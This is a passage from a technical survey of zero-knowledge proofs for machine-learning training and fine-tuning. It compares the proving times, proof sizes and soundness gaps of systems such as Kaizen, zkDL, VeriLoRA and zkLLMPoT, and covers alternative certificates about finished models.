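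The recursive part should grow slowly with network size, because the verifier's work does. On this estimate, it would take somewhat more than 100 of the roughly 900 seconds that Kaizen needs for a step of the larger network, and the proof of the step itself would take most of the rest. The evidence for this estimate is weak, because it consists of two timings on one small network, run on a different machine.

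### Fifteen minutes for sixteen images

The main benchmark is a version of VGG-11, an image classifier, trained on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 photographs. The preprint of February 2024 and the version published later that year have different results:

| | Preprint | Published version, as later papers cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time per step | 22 min | 882 s (14.7 min) |
| Proof size | 1.36 MB | 1.63 MB |
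| Verification time | 103 ms | 130 ms |
| Speed-up over generic recursion | 43× | 24× |
| Memory saving over generic recursion | at least 224× | 27× |

The times and sizes in the right-hand column come from Liang and colleagues, and the comparison with generic recursion comes from *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025). The published prover is about a third faster, but its proof is larger and slower to check.

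Generic recursion here means a general-purpose proof system that treats both the training step and the earlier proof as a long list of constraints. The speed-ups imply that the generic system takes about 16 hours per step in the preprint and about 6 hours in the later version. Kaizen's published advantage is smaller because the generic system improved more than Kaizen did.

Liang and colleagues also list 218 seconds for Kaizen in a separate column for commitments. It isn't clear that this is the time to commit to the weights, because the 3,690 seconds in the same column for Garg and colleagues' logistic regression was the time for the data checks. If the 218 seconds recur at every step and are added to the 882, a step takes about 18 minutes.

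Kaizen's network is smaller than the original VGG-11, which has about 133 million weights, most of them in fully connected layers designed for larger photographs. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes Kaizen's network as a simplified version whose architecture Kaizen's preprint doesn't specify. The eight convolutional layers have 9.2 million weights at their usual widths, so Kaizen probably simplified the network mainly by shrinking the fully connected layers.

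At those widths, a forward pass needs about 153 million multiplications per image. With additions and the backward pass, a step on 16 images takes about 15 billion operations. A server processor that performs a trillion operations per second would finish the step in 0.015 seconds, so Kaizen's proving overhead is roughly 60,000 times. The estimate for zkLLM's forward pass was a little over 2,000 times, but both the prover and the baseline in that estimate used a graphics processor.

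Srivastava and colleagues compare Kaizen with their own method, in which an auditor repeats the training and copies the trainer's rounding decisions where the two machines might differ. With their method, training and auditing VGG-11 together take 6 seconds per step at the same batch size. This is 220 times as fast as the 22 minutes reported in Kaizen's preprint and 147 times as fast as the 882 seconds in the published version. However, the auditor sees the weights and the data, and the client has to trust at least one auditor. Kaizen doesn't require revealing the weights and data or trusting an auditor, and once the proof exists, a new verifier can check it in a fraction of a second instead of repeating the run.

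### One pass over CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass in batches of 16 takes 3,125 steps. At 882 seconds per step, the prover would need 32 days, or 40 days if the 218 seconds are additional. At the preprint's speed, it would need 48 days. Repeating the computation with Srivastava and colleagues' method would take about five hours.

A single pass rarely produces a good classifier. Srivastava and colleagues trained a different network, ResNet-50, on the same photographs for 100 passes and reached 90.7% accuracy. Kaizen would take 8.7 years to prove a run of that length, and the proof would still be 1.63 megabytes.

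Proving different steps on different machines could shorten the wait, but the recursive part must be done in order because each proof needs the one before it. If that part takes 104 seconds per step, as on LeNet, it would take just under four days for one pass, even with unlimited machines.

Dividing Kaizen's 882 seconds by 16 gives an average of 55 seconds per training image in the batch. Srivastava and colleagues cite more than eight minutes for a zkCNN proof covering 20 images, or at least 24 seconds each, which is less than half of Kaizen's time. zkCNN took 88.3 seconds to prove one classification by the larger VGG16, but that figure is for a single image, so comparing it with Kaizen's batch average would make training seem faster to prove than inference.

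Newer inference provers widen the gap. Polyhedra, a company that develops proof software, reports proving VGG-16 inference on a CIFAR-10 image in about 2.2 seconds on one processor core. Kaizen's time per training image is 25 times as long. A forward pass of VGG-16 on an image of this size needs about 313 million multiplications, while the forward and backward passes of VGG-11 need about 460 million, so the extra arithmetic explains a factor of only 1.5. The rest comes from some mixture of newer software, different hardware, the higher precision of training, the fresh commitments and the recursion, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

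A prover that took the same time per multiplication as Polyhedra's would prove a batch of 16 training images in about 52 seconds and a pass over CIFAR-10 in less than two days. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out everything that training adds besides multiplications. Still, it suggests that much of the 32 days is due to the slowness of 2024's provers and could be cut without changing the basic method.

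### Why zkDL is a thousand times faster

Both provers handle about 10 million weights, but zkDL takes 0.84 seconds per step. The batches differ in size, so the gap per image is larger, about 4,200 times. For the verifier, the advantage is on the other side. The following table extends both systems to 100 passes over CIFAR-10, with zkDL proving groups of 1,024 steps:

| | zkDL | Kaizen |
|---|---|---|
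| Network | fully connected, 10.5 million weights | convolutional, 10.1 million weights |
| Hardware for the prover | one A100 graphics processor | ordinary processors (CPUs) |
| Batch size | 64 | 16 |
| Proving time per image | 0.013 s | 55 s |
| Proving time, 100 passes | 19 hours | 8.7 years |
| Data sent to the verifier, 100 passes | 680 MB | 1.63 MB |
| Verification time, 100 passes | 4.1 hours | 0.13 s |

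Part of the difference in proving time comes from grouping steps. zkDL takes 6.2 seconds when it proves one step at a time and folds only the layers, so folding 16 steps together accounts for a factor of about seven. The remaining difference is a factor of about 140.

The convolutional network also requires more work from the prover. Although its batch is four times smaller, each step needs nearly four times as many multiplications, because each weight is applied at many positions in the image. It also produces about 2.4 million activation values, versus half a million in zkDL's network. This could account for a factor of up to five, but the factor may be lower, since zkDL's proving time depends mostly on the number of weights, which is about the same in both networks.

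That leaves a factor of between 30 and 140 to be explained by the hardware and the design of the proof. A graphics processor could plausibly account for much of this factor, because it can carry out many field operations in parallel. But this is uncertain, because Sun and colleagues reported CPU timings of under a minute per step for the first version of zkDL on a much larger network, though those timings probably left out the commitments.

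Recursion seems to add little proving time directly, if the estimate from LeNet is roughly right, but it restricts the choice of proof system. A prover can include a verifier's work in the next proof only if the verifier has little work to do. zkDL's verifier needs about 195 seconds on a graphics processor for a group of 1,024 steps, and proving that work would take far longer than the training proof itself. Combining zkDL's grouping with Kaizen's short final proof would therefore require a different commitment scheme with a faster verifier.

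Whether the extra proving time is worthwhile depends on who checks the proof. A single auditor with a graphics processor can spend four hours checking zkDL's 680 megabytes. If thousands of customers each want to check a model before using it, a proof they can check in 0.13 seconds is much more convenient, though one trusted auditor could also do the four-hour check for all of them.

### Faster and more parallel recursion

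Li and Fan found that SUMMER, their recursive prover for recurrent networks, is 8.5 times as fast as an IVC baseline and uses 11.6 times less memory. SUMMER takes 70.1 seconds per step for 12 million weights, so the baseline would need about ten minutes. It uses LogUp lookups for softmax and the activation function tanh, and folds the proofs and commitments of the steps together with Merkle trees. Its proof is a tenth the size of Kaizen's. Its proving time per step is also 12.6 times shorter than Kaizen's, but SUMMER was tested on a small recurrent network that predicts characters and Kaizen on an image classifier, so only the comparison with the IVC baseline shows how much the method improves on earlier recursion.

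Xia and colleagues report that VeriDP's recursive proofs of private training take 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example to generate on one processor core, for models of up to 11.2 million parameters. Even the longest of these times is less than a sixth of Kaizen's 55 seconds per image. The researchers name memory as the main limit, which suggests that a larger model would need a machine with more memory before proving time became the obstacle.

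Other systems merge proofs after making them separately. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a prover for fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. The prover folds 10,000 step proofs into one in 8.7 minutes on four graphics processors. Folding takes 0.05 seconds per step, compared with the 16.8 to 31.2 seconds Xia and colleagues report for making each step's proof, so it adds less than 1% to the total proving time.

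Merging the step proofs saves the verifier a large amount of time and data. Checking 10,000 step proofs one at a time would take 76 seconds and require 2.2 gigabytes of data, while the merged proof is 2.6 megabytes and takes 132 milliseconds to check. A further merge produces a 4.1-megabyte proof of the full run, which takes 181 milliseconds to check. Doubling the number of graphics processors less than doubles the folding speed, because the processors compete for memory bandwidth. Xia and colleagues list the size of the fine-tuned model as not reported, so the result is better evidence of the computation needed for folding than of the computation needed to prove a step.

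A prover can also avoid the long chain by merging proofs in pairs. It would combine the proofs of steps 1 and 2, steps 3 and 4, and so on, then combine the results in pairs until one proof remains. The 3,125 proofs from one pass over CIFAR-10 would become one after 12 rounds, and many machines could share the work of each early round. *ZKTorch* (2025) uses parallel merging for proofs of inference, building on Mira, a scheme for combining proofs that adds little work for the prover and keeps the final proof small. For training, the merge must also check that the weights at the end of one part match those at the start of the next.

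A proof of a training run doesn't show that the trainer had a right to the data. Sharma's thesis addresses this with the example of a bank that suspects another company of training on stolen customer records. The bank publishes a commitment to its records. The trainer proves each gradient step with sumchecks adapted from Kaizen and shows which training records belong to the bank's set, without revealing the records to the auditor.

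Sharma tested the method on linear and logistic regression with up to 23 features and batches of up to 256 records. Proving a step took about 3 seconds and checking it about half a second. The step proofs reached 80 kilobytes, and the check on each record added 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds. The prover keeps a separate proof for every step, so the total proof size grows with the number of steps, unlike Kaizen's.

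The method also uses two separate commitments to the training data, one for the gradient calculation and one for the comparison with the bank's records. It assumes that both contain the same data but doesn't prove it, so a dishonest trainer could commit to the stolen records for training and to harmless ones for the comparison. Sharma ranks closing this gap as the highest priority for future work.

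## VeriLoRA: proving a fine-tuning step on models of up to 13 billion parameters

zkDL and Kaizen time whole training steps, which doesn't reveal how much of the time goes into the backward pass. VeriLoRA times the forward and backward passes separately, with the same prover, model, input and graphics processor, on language models up to a thousand times larger than Kaizen's network. The two proofs take about equally long. That result depends on how VeriLoRA trains, because it leaves nearly all the weights unchanged and so skips one of the two backward products that full training needs.

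Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first presented VeriLoRA as *zkLoRA*. They renamed it for the version that appeared at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2026.

### Small matrices beside frozen weights

Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a narrower task by training it further on a smaller dataset. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original table of weights *W* and adds the product of two thin tables:

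*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

For a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank *r* is small, such as 8. Training changes only *A* and *B*, which together form an adapter. *B* usually starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that, compared with full fine-tuning with Adam, it reduces the number of trainable weights for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, by a factor of 10,000 and the graphics memory needed to a third.

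The small layer from the section on training steps shows how the gradients work. It has an input *X* = (2, 3) and an output gradient d*Y* = (1, −2), so the gradient of the full table has rows (2, −4) and (3, −6). Let *B* be the column (1, 2) and *A* the row (3, −1). The adapter's gradients are

d*B* = d*W*′ · *A*<sup>T</sup> = (10, 15)  and  d*A* = *B*<sup>T</sup> · d*W*′ = (8, −16).

A trainer can get the same numbers without computing d*W*′. Multiplying d*Y* by *A*<sup>T</sup> gives 5, and 5 times *X* is (10, 15). Multiplying *X* by *B* gives 8, and 8 times d*Y* is (8, −16). In a large model, this shortcut avoids building a table as big as the weights.

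Full training takes six operations per weight and token. LoRA avoids nearly all of the two that compute the gradient for the weights themselves, which leaves about four. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for developers, likewise puts LoRA's computation at about 67% of that of full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the backward pass needs about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, instead of twice as much.

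The prover saves even more on commitments. For the layer of 1,024 by 1,024 weights and a rank of 8, the adapter has 16,384 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many as *W*. With 64 tokens and Adam, a training step on the adapter adds about 328,000 committed entries (2.5 times as many as for inference), compared with 4.5 million for full training (34 times as many).

The prover doesn't need a fresh commitment to *W*′ either. A sumcheck that uses *W*′ ends in a claim about the value of *W*′ at one random point, which is the sum of the values of *W* and *BA* at that point. The prover can open the old commitment to *W* and prove the value of *BA* with a short sumcheck over the *r* columns of *B* and rows of *A*.

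### Three phases and five sub-protocols

Liao and colleagues apply LoRA to only one table of weights in each layer, the value projection of the attention mechanism. Attention compares a "query" computed from each token with a "key" computed from every earlier token, and uses the results to set how much each token's "value" contributes to a weighted sum. The value projection produces these values.

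Each training step has three phases. In the first, the prover runs a batch through all the layers and proves each layer's output. In the second, it works back from the last layer to the first and proves the gradients of *A* and *B*. In the third, it proves the update, which is plain gradient descent. The proof hides the original weights, the adapters, the intermediate values and the training data. Five sub-protocols do the work:

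| Sub-protocol | What it proves | Main technique |
|---|---|---|
| zkMat | products and sums of tables | sumcheck |
| zkElementProd | products of matching entries | lookups |
| zkTranspose | swapping rows and columns | lookups |
| zkSwiGLU | the activation and its derivative | lookups |
| zkSoftmax | attention shares | lookups and products |

The activation protocol first divides each input by a fixed scale, which keeps the lookup table to a moderate size. With a scale of 256, an input of 1,000 becomes 4 with a remainder of −24, because 4 × 256 − 24 = 1,000. One lookup shows that the output is the one paired with 4, another shows that the division is correct, and a third shows that the remainder lies between −128 and 127.

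For softmax, VeriLoRA avoids division by shifting the scores. Suppose the scores are 1 and 2. Their exponentials add up to 10.107, whose natural logarithm is 2.313. Subtracting this from both scores gives −1.313 and −0.313, and the exponentials of these numbers, 0.269 and 0.731, are already the correct shares. The prover then splits each exponent into digits to keep the lookup tables small. For the first share, 1.313 = 1 + 0.3 + 0.013, and

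e<sup>−1</sup> × e<sup>−0.3</sup> × e<sup>−0.013</sup> = 0.368 × 0.741 × 0.987 = 0.269.

The actual prover uses five digits, each with a table of 65,536 rows.

Liao and colleagues list three checks for softmax, covering the split into digits, the lookups and the final product. A sound proof must also show that the outputs add up to one. Otherwise a prover could raise the shift by 0.693, halving every output, and still pass all three checks.

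The sub-protocols for transposes and for products of matching entries seem to do unnecessary work. Sumcheck can handle a transposed table without a separate proof, because the transposed table's value at a random point (*u*, *v*) is the original's value at (*v*, *u*). Products of matching entries don't need a lookup table, since Liang and colleagues prove them with direct algebraic constraints. A table with a row for every pair of factors also grows quickly, and 65,536 rows are only enough for pairs of 8-bit numbers. A better design could probably save some of VeriLoRA's proving time, particularly in the backward pass, where most of the transposes occur.

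### Two to four minutes for one example

Liao and colleagues tested six open models on a single A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Each batch held one example from C4, a public collection of English web text.

| Model | Proving time | Commitment time | Commitment size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion | 121.93 s | 156 s | 136 MB | 1.87 s |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | between | 285 s | 165 MB | 1.95 s |
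| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | between | 232 s | 183 MB | 2.23 s |
| LLaMA-3.2, 11 billion | between | 299 s | 228 MB | 2.99 s |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | between | 304 s | 225 MB | 3.49 s |
| OPT, 13 billion | 249.38 s | 554 s | 233 MB | 3.73 s |

The paper gives exact proving times only for the fastest and slowest cases and shows the others as bars in a chart. The proving time doesn't include the commitment time, which is longer in both of those cases.

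The charts also plot each phase separately. The axes for the forward and backward passes both end at 140 seconds, and the axis for the update ends at 0.2 seconds. Since the total for OPT-13B is 249 seconds, each pass must take between about 109 and 140 seconds to prove. The backward pass therefore takes between 0.8 and 1.3 times as long to prove as the forward pass, which is consistent with the ratio of one expected from LoRA's arithmetic.

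Memory was not an obstacle at this size because the prover works through the layers one at a time. It allocates a total of 2.6 to 3.9 terabytes over a whole step but never needs more than 80 gigabytes at once.

The paper doesn't state the length of the examples or the rank of the adapters, so these times can't be converted into a time per token. The 327 seconds that Xia and colleagues measured with 2,048 tokens is 31% longer than the slowest case in the paper. The forward pass, at no more than 140 seconds, looks surprisingly fast next to zkLLM's 803 seconds, since VeriLoRA uses largely the same techniques and the same type of processor. Shorter examples or a proof that covers fewer operations could explain the difference.

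### Overhead against ordinary fine-tuning

A fine-tuning step of the 3-billion-parameter model takes 0.89 seconds without a proof. The proof takes 137 times as long, or 312 times with the commitments. Liao and colleagues' measurements for this model are well below the slowdown they describe, which is about three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000.

LLaMA-2-7B has a baseline of 1.12 seconds. Its proving time is between the two published extremes, so proving takes 109 to 223 times as long as the baseline, or 316 to 430 times as long with the commitments included.

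The baselines are slow. LLaMA-2-7B has more than twice as many weights as the 3-billion-parameter model, but its step takes only 26% longer. If arithmetic took up most of the time, its step would take about twice as long as the smaller model's. The processor probably spends much of each step waiting or starting new operations, as often happens with a batch of one.

The overhead would be larger relative to a more efficient trainer. If the example has 2,048 tokens, LoRA needs about 25 trillion operations for the 3-billion-parameter model, which an A100 at half its peak speed finishes in 0.16 seconds. The proof would then take about 770 times as long as the training step, or about 1,760 times with the commitments. Shorter examples would raise both figures. "Three orders of magnitude" therefore fairly describes the overhead relative to efficient training, although it doesn't follow from the paper's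 own baseline.

### What the commitment time covers

The two versions of the paper report the same commitment times but explain them differently. *zkLoRA* attributes them to the relevant intermediate computations, and the commitment step in its security analysis includes the intermediate values and the training batch. The conference version attributes them to the model's weights, and its commitment step includes only the original weights and the initial adapters.

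The difference matters because one commitment to the frozen weights can be reused for every step, while the intermediate values need a new one each time. Over 1,000 steps, proving the fine-tuning of OPT-13B would take 69 hours if the 554 seconds are needed only once, and 223 hours if they are needed at every step.

The measurements don't establish whether the commitment time covers the weights. In both the OPT and LLaMA-2 families, the larger model has nearly twice as many weights as the smaller one. For OPT, the commitment time also nearly doubles, from 285 to 554 seconds, as expected if it does cover them. For LLaMA-2, it rises by only 31%, from 232 to 304 seconds.

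In any case, the prover must make some commitments anew for each proof. VeriLoRA's lookup argument requires commitments to every list of looked-up values, a count for each table row, and two lists of fractions. If the published commitment times cover only the weights, the 122 to 249 seconds of proving time must include this work. Liang and colleagues treat the two kinds of commitment separately in their own system, which reuses the commitment to the weights and makes new ones for the activations in each audit.

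### Gaps in the gradient equations

A proof of training is only as good as the training procedure it encodes, and the equations that Liao and colleagues give for the backward pass are incomplete. The clearest gap concerns the residual path. In each layer, the model adds the attention output *O* to the layer's input to get *R*. It then normalises *R*, sends the result through a feed-forward block *F*, and adds *R* again:

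*X*<sub>out</sub> = *R* + *F*(Norm(*R*)).

The gradient reaches *O* by two routes, one through *F* and one directly through the added *R*. The published equation omits the direct route, the residual path. Suppose, to simplify, that *F*(Norm(*R*)) rises by 0.1 when *R* rises by 1. The correct gradient is then 1.1 times the incoming one, but the equation gives 0.1 times. Over ten such layers, the correct factor is 2.6, but the equation gives one ten-billionth, which would round to zero in most fixed-point systems.

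The derivative of normalisation is also incomplete. The equation multiplies the gradient by the trained scale γ but leaves out the division by the token's standard deviation and the two correction terms. For example, LayerNorm turns a token with only two values, 1 and 3, into −1 and 1, and it would do the same with 1 and 4 or with 2 and 3. Small changes to the inputs therefore have no effect, so the correct gradient is zero. With γ = 1, the published equation instead passes the incoming gradient on unchanged. Real tokens have thousands of values, so the correction terms are much smaller, but the missing division still gives the gradient the wrong size.

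None of the five sub-protocols handles the inverse square root in normalisation, even in the forward pass. Liao and colleagues also say that LLaMA uses LayerNorm, whereas Liang and colleagues correctly list RMSNorm for LLaMA and LayerNorm for OPT.

The equations also omit the gradient of the layer's input, which the layer below needs. They start from the gradient of the layer's output and end at its adapter. To compute the missing gradient, the prover must also go back through the queries and keys, which requires the derivative of softmax. The query, key and value projections hold about a quarter of the weights in a layer of LLaMA-2-13B. On the other hand, the equations do more work than necessary to get the adapter's gradients, because they compute the full table d*W*′ first. If the prototype follows them exactly, a complete backward pass would need roughly 30% more matrix work, not counting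 the products inside attention.

The protocol also contains no explicit proof for the final output and the loss, which is the only place the correct next tokens enter the computation. Without that proof, a trainer could start the backward pass from a gradient of its choice and still prove every later operation correctly.

Several of the printed equations multiply matrices whose dimensions don't match, so they may be only a sketch of what the prototype does. The code is public and may include the missing terms. The paper doesn't report the loss or accuracy of any model trained this way, which would be the simplest evidence that the gradients are correct and that fixed-point arithmetic is precise enough for them. The published timings are good evidence of how fast individual operations can be proved at this scale, but weaker evidence of how long it would take to prove a complete, correct step.

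### From one example to a fine-tuning run

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* includes a fine-tuning experiment with 10,000 examples, which is small for the field. With one example per step, VeriLoRA would take 14 days to prove a single pass over 10,000 examples for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 29 days for OPT-13B. If the commitment times recur at every step, the proofs would take 32 and 93 days. Training the smaller model without a proof would take about two and a half hours.

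A hundred processors working in parallel could prove the run for OPT-13B in about seven hours, not counting recurring commitments. The verifier would still need about ten hours to check 10,000 steps, because VeriLoRA produces a separate set of proofs for each step and doesn't merge them. These estimates assume examples as long as those in the paper's tests, but examples that teach a model to reason are often much longer.

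Training only the value projections would probably also give a weaker model. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters on the attention tables alone did clearly worse than those on the feed-forward blocks, even with about the same number of trainable weights. Extending VeriLoRA to the feed-forward blocks should add little proving time at a low rank, since the gradient already passes through them and the update takes a fraction of a second. But adapters are no longer small at high ranks, and with a rank of 256 on all layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, they have 700 million weights.

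Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a score for each answer, seems better suited to this kind of proof. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters of rank 1, with about 3 million weights for the same model, learned as well as full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. A proof would also have to cover generating and scoring the answers, which VeriLoRA does not cover.

### What full training would add

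If the trainer updated all the weights, the prover would need the third matrix product for every layer. For OPT-13B, this would raise the proving time from 249 seconds to 374 if matrix products took up all the prover's time. The increase would be smaller in practice, because some of that time goes into lookups that the third product doesn't require.

The time to prove the update would grow much more if all the weights were trained. With a rank of 8, the adapters on OPT-13B's value projections have about 3.3 million weights, one four-thousandth of the model. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the update would take 13 minutes to prove instead of 0.2 seconds. This estimate is probably too high, since fixed delays likely account for much of the 0.2 seconds, but it covers only plain gradient descent. Adam needs at least four roundings per weight, or about 13 million for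 the adapters and 52 billion for the whole model. Leaving out Adam therefore makes little difference to VeriLoRA's timings but would make a large difference to those of full training.

The prover would also lose the benefit of frozen weights and need a new commitment to the whole model after each step. Adapters can't remove this work from pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. Thinking Machines Lab reports general agreement that LoRA underperforms in settings that resemble pre-training, because the datasets hold more information than the adapters can store.

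## Proving something about the finished model instead

Proving each of 10,000 fine-tuning steps would take VeriLoRA weeks. A prover can avoid most of that work by proving a statement about the finished model instead. Researchers have tried three such statements: that the weights are close to the best solution of the training problem, that the model passes a stability test, and that it reaches a stated loss on test data an auditor picked. None of these is a proof of training as Garg and colleagues defined it, because none shows that the weights came from a declared procedure.

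### How close the weights are to the optimum

Training searches for the weights with the lowest loss. At this optimum, *w*<sub>opt</sub>, the gradient is zero, since otherwise a small step could lower the loss further. The optimum-vicinity method of Tan and colleagues uses this fact to check a model without following its training. It rests on the inequality

‖*w* − *w*<sub>opt</sub>‖ ≤ ‖∇*L*(*w*)‖ / λ.

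The double bars denote the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The constant λ comes from regularisation, a penalty of (λ/2)‖*w*‖² that trainers commonly add to the loss to keep the weights small. The prover shows that the right-hand side is below an agreed limit ε, so nobody needs to know *w*<sub>opt</sub>.

For example, a model with one weight might have the loss ½(*w* − 3)² + ½*w*², with λ = 1. The gradient is 2*w* − 3, which is zero at *w* = 1.5. If the trainer stops at 1.6, the gradient is 0.2, so the inequality guarantees that the weight is within 0.2 of the minimum. The true distance is 0.1. The bound is loose because it leaves out the curvature of the first term and uses only that of the penalty.

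The inequality requires a convex loss, which deep networks generally lack. Tan and colleagues tested logistic regression and support vector machines, which separate two classes by as wide a margin as possible. They also cite work that recasts the training of two-layer networks, and of some convolutional and attention networks, as convex problems. But they say their method can't handle the kind of network whose training Kaizen proves.

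The prover computes one gradient, at the final weights, over the whole dataset. The proof is therefore the same size whether training took ten passes through the data or 1,000, though it still grows with the number of records. Language models typically read most of their pre-training data only once or a few times, so even if their loss were convex, this check would avoid few of the matrix products.

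Rounding must not make the bound look smaller than it is, so the prover keeps a lower and an upper limit for every value, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. If one number lies between 1.2 and 1.3 and another between 2.0 and 2.1, their product lies between 2.40 and 2.73, which the prover records to one decimal place as 2.4 and 2.8. For the curve that turns a score into a probability, the prover uses two sets of straight lines, one always below the curve and one always above.

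### Choosing among a thousand seeds

The method saves time and also addresses a weakness mentioned earlier, which is that a prover that picks its own random seed can try many and prove only the run it prefers. Tan and colleagues measured how much this helps a dishonest prover. On each of five datasets, they trained 1,000 logistic regressions with different seeds and counted the test records where at least one seed reversed a reference model's prediction. The table covers only confident predictions, where the reference model's probability was outside the 45% to 55% range. The last three columns describe the new proof.

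| Dataset | Records | Features | Confident predictions some seed reverses | Proving time | Data exchanged | Proved ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30,162 | 44 | 3.7% | 13 min | 4.3 GB | 0.0073 |
| Bank | 45,211 | 51 | 3.3% | 23 min | 11.7 GB | 0.0084 |
| Heart | 246,013 | 121 | 1.5% | 4.9 h | 106 GB | 0.0081 |
| Chess1 | 524,287 | 19 | 13.5% | 1.7 h | 139 GB | 0.0077 |
| Chess2 | 1,048,575 | 19 | 13.4% | 3.4 h | 203 GB | 0.0080 |

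A prover can't reverse all of these predictions at once, because different records may need different seeds. But it could target one loan applicant and search for a seed that leads to that person's rejection.

Of 1,000 random models within a distance ε = 0.01 of the optimum, none reversed a confident prediction. This is a weak test, since an attacker would aim the change at a particular record. A theorem gives a firmer limit for logistic regression, where the predicted probability moves by at most 0.25 × ‖*x*‖ × ε and *x* is the list of the record's features. With ε = 0.01 and a feature list of length 20, that is five percentage points, and most records in the five datasets stay below that. But ε has to be small. At ε = 0.1, the nearby models reversed at least 89% of the unconfident predictions, about twice as many as the seeds did.

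Tan and colleagues compared their proof with one that covers all 1,000 passes through the data. Their proof covers one pass instead of 1,000, but each multiplication of two ranges needs four products, so it is about 246 times smaller when counted in logic gates. It is only 3.7 to 4.6 times smaller when counted in field multiplications, which are closer to what sumcheck provers work with. By that count, a run of fewer than about 220 passes would take less work to prove in full.

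They also estimate that Garg and colleagues' method would take about 145 hours for 1,000 passes over a dataset similar to Heart, 30 times as long as their own method. They call the comparison rough because the underlying proof systems differ.

### A stability test for deep networks

For deep networks, *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) replaces the distance to the optimum with a test of stability. The prover takes a small random batch, measures how sensitive the loss is to a slight shift in the weights, updates the weights and repeats this a few times. If this sensitivity stays steady, the model tends to do well on new data.

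Proving five rounds of the test, with eight images each, would take an estimated 89 minutes for VGG-11. Proving 150 passes of training would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. Both figures are extrapolations from Kaizen's published times. The test still includes backward passes, but proving it takes about as much work as proving ten training steps, instead of 484,000.

The proof certifies only the result of the test, which is statistically related to the quality of the model. Across 1,152 image classifiers, the result had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the gap between training and test loss, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An auditor also has to set a pass mark using models of known quality.

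### Test data chosen after the weights are fixed

zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues released in October 2026, applies to language models and needs no backward pass at all. The auditor first sets the loss function and the range of acceptable values, and the trainer commits to the weights. Only then does the auditor choose the test sequences. The trainer runs them through the model and proves the resulting loss.

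This order prevents the trainer from fitting the model to the test. The sequences are public, so the trainer can't swap them for easier ones either. If the model gives three correct next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the loss is

−log 0.5 − log 0.25 − log 0.1 = 0.69 + 1.39 + 2.30 = 4.38,

or 1.46 per token. The proof shows that the committed weights produce this number on these sequences.

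The auditor can ask other questions by changing the loss function or the text. The difference in loss between two groups of texts can measure fairness. An unusually low loss on a single text suggests that the model memorised it, and the loss on refusals of harmful requests can serve as a safety check. The trainer can also commit to an earlier version of the model and prove that the new one does better.

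zkLLMPoT proves inference followed by a loss calculation, so the computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps. Liang and colleagues compare their times with Kaizen's 882 seconds per step, but the two proofs establish different things.

### Proving times added up from separate operations

The main results are for sequences of 512 tokens on one A100:

| Model | Committing to the weights | Proving | Verification | Proof size |
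|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 171 s | 41.0 s | 0.41 s | 16.9 MiB |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 206 s | 42.4 s | 0.42 s | 19.9 MiB |
| Llama, 1.1 billion | 138 s | 53.2 s | 0.42 s | 17.3 MiB |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 175 s | 58.8 s | 0.43 s | 17.0 MiB |

Proving takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The commitment takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for a model that size, but the trainer can reuse it in later audits.

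None of these times comes from an end-to-end proof. Liang and colleagues timed the main types of operation separately, on tables of synthetic numbers with the right shape, and added up the times, weighted by how often each model uses each operation. In the study of larger models, they also interpolated some times from other sizes. They report no proved loss for a trained model on real text.

A complete proof could take longer, for instance because the prover would have to move the weights in and out of the graphics processor's memory piece by piece. At 32 bytes per number, 13 billion weights fill 416 gigabytes, ten times the memory of the processor used in the tests.

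Softmax takes 56% to 64% of the proving time for the four models in the table, while the matrix products with the weights take only 4 to 6 seconds. This helps explain why proving time grows more slowly than model size. The largest model has 104 times as many parameters as the smallest, which has 125 million, but takes only 8.3 times as long to prove. Proving time rises faster with sequence length, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the length.

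A sequence of 512 tokens is about a page of text, and a serious audit would need many sequences. Proving a hundred would take about 3.6 hours for the 13-billion-parameter model. Newer provers could presumably shorten this, since any prover for inference can be used for the audit. Sable takes 0.023 seconds per token for a model with 32.5 billion parameters, compared with 0.26 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter model, though Sable doesn't hide the weights.

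### One model, several possible histories

A proof about a finished model can't show how its weights were produced, including how much computing power was used to train them. Suppose one company trains a model from scratch, and another downloads the published weights and commits to them. Both can prove the same loss, although the second company did no training. Such a proof therefore can't show whether a training run stayed below a legal compute threshold.

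A finished model can sometimes give a hint about how it was trained. Tan and colleagues consider a trainer who claims to have used a procedure that needs twice the computation per step but actually used the ordinary one. In their stability test, where lower is better, the model trained as claimed scored 1.1 and the other scored 5.7. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and a trainer who produced an equally stable model with less computation would pass.

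Different data can also lead to the same weights. A training step uses the average gradient over a batch. Two records with gradients of 1 and 3 move a weight as far as two records with gradients of 2 each, so a trainer could train on the first pair and later claim to have used the second. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves more generally that if every step on either of two datasets has an exact counterpart on the other, both datasets lead to the same set of possible models.

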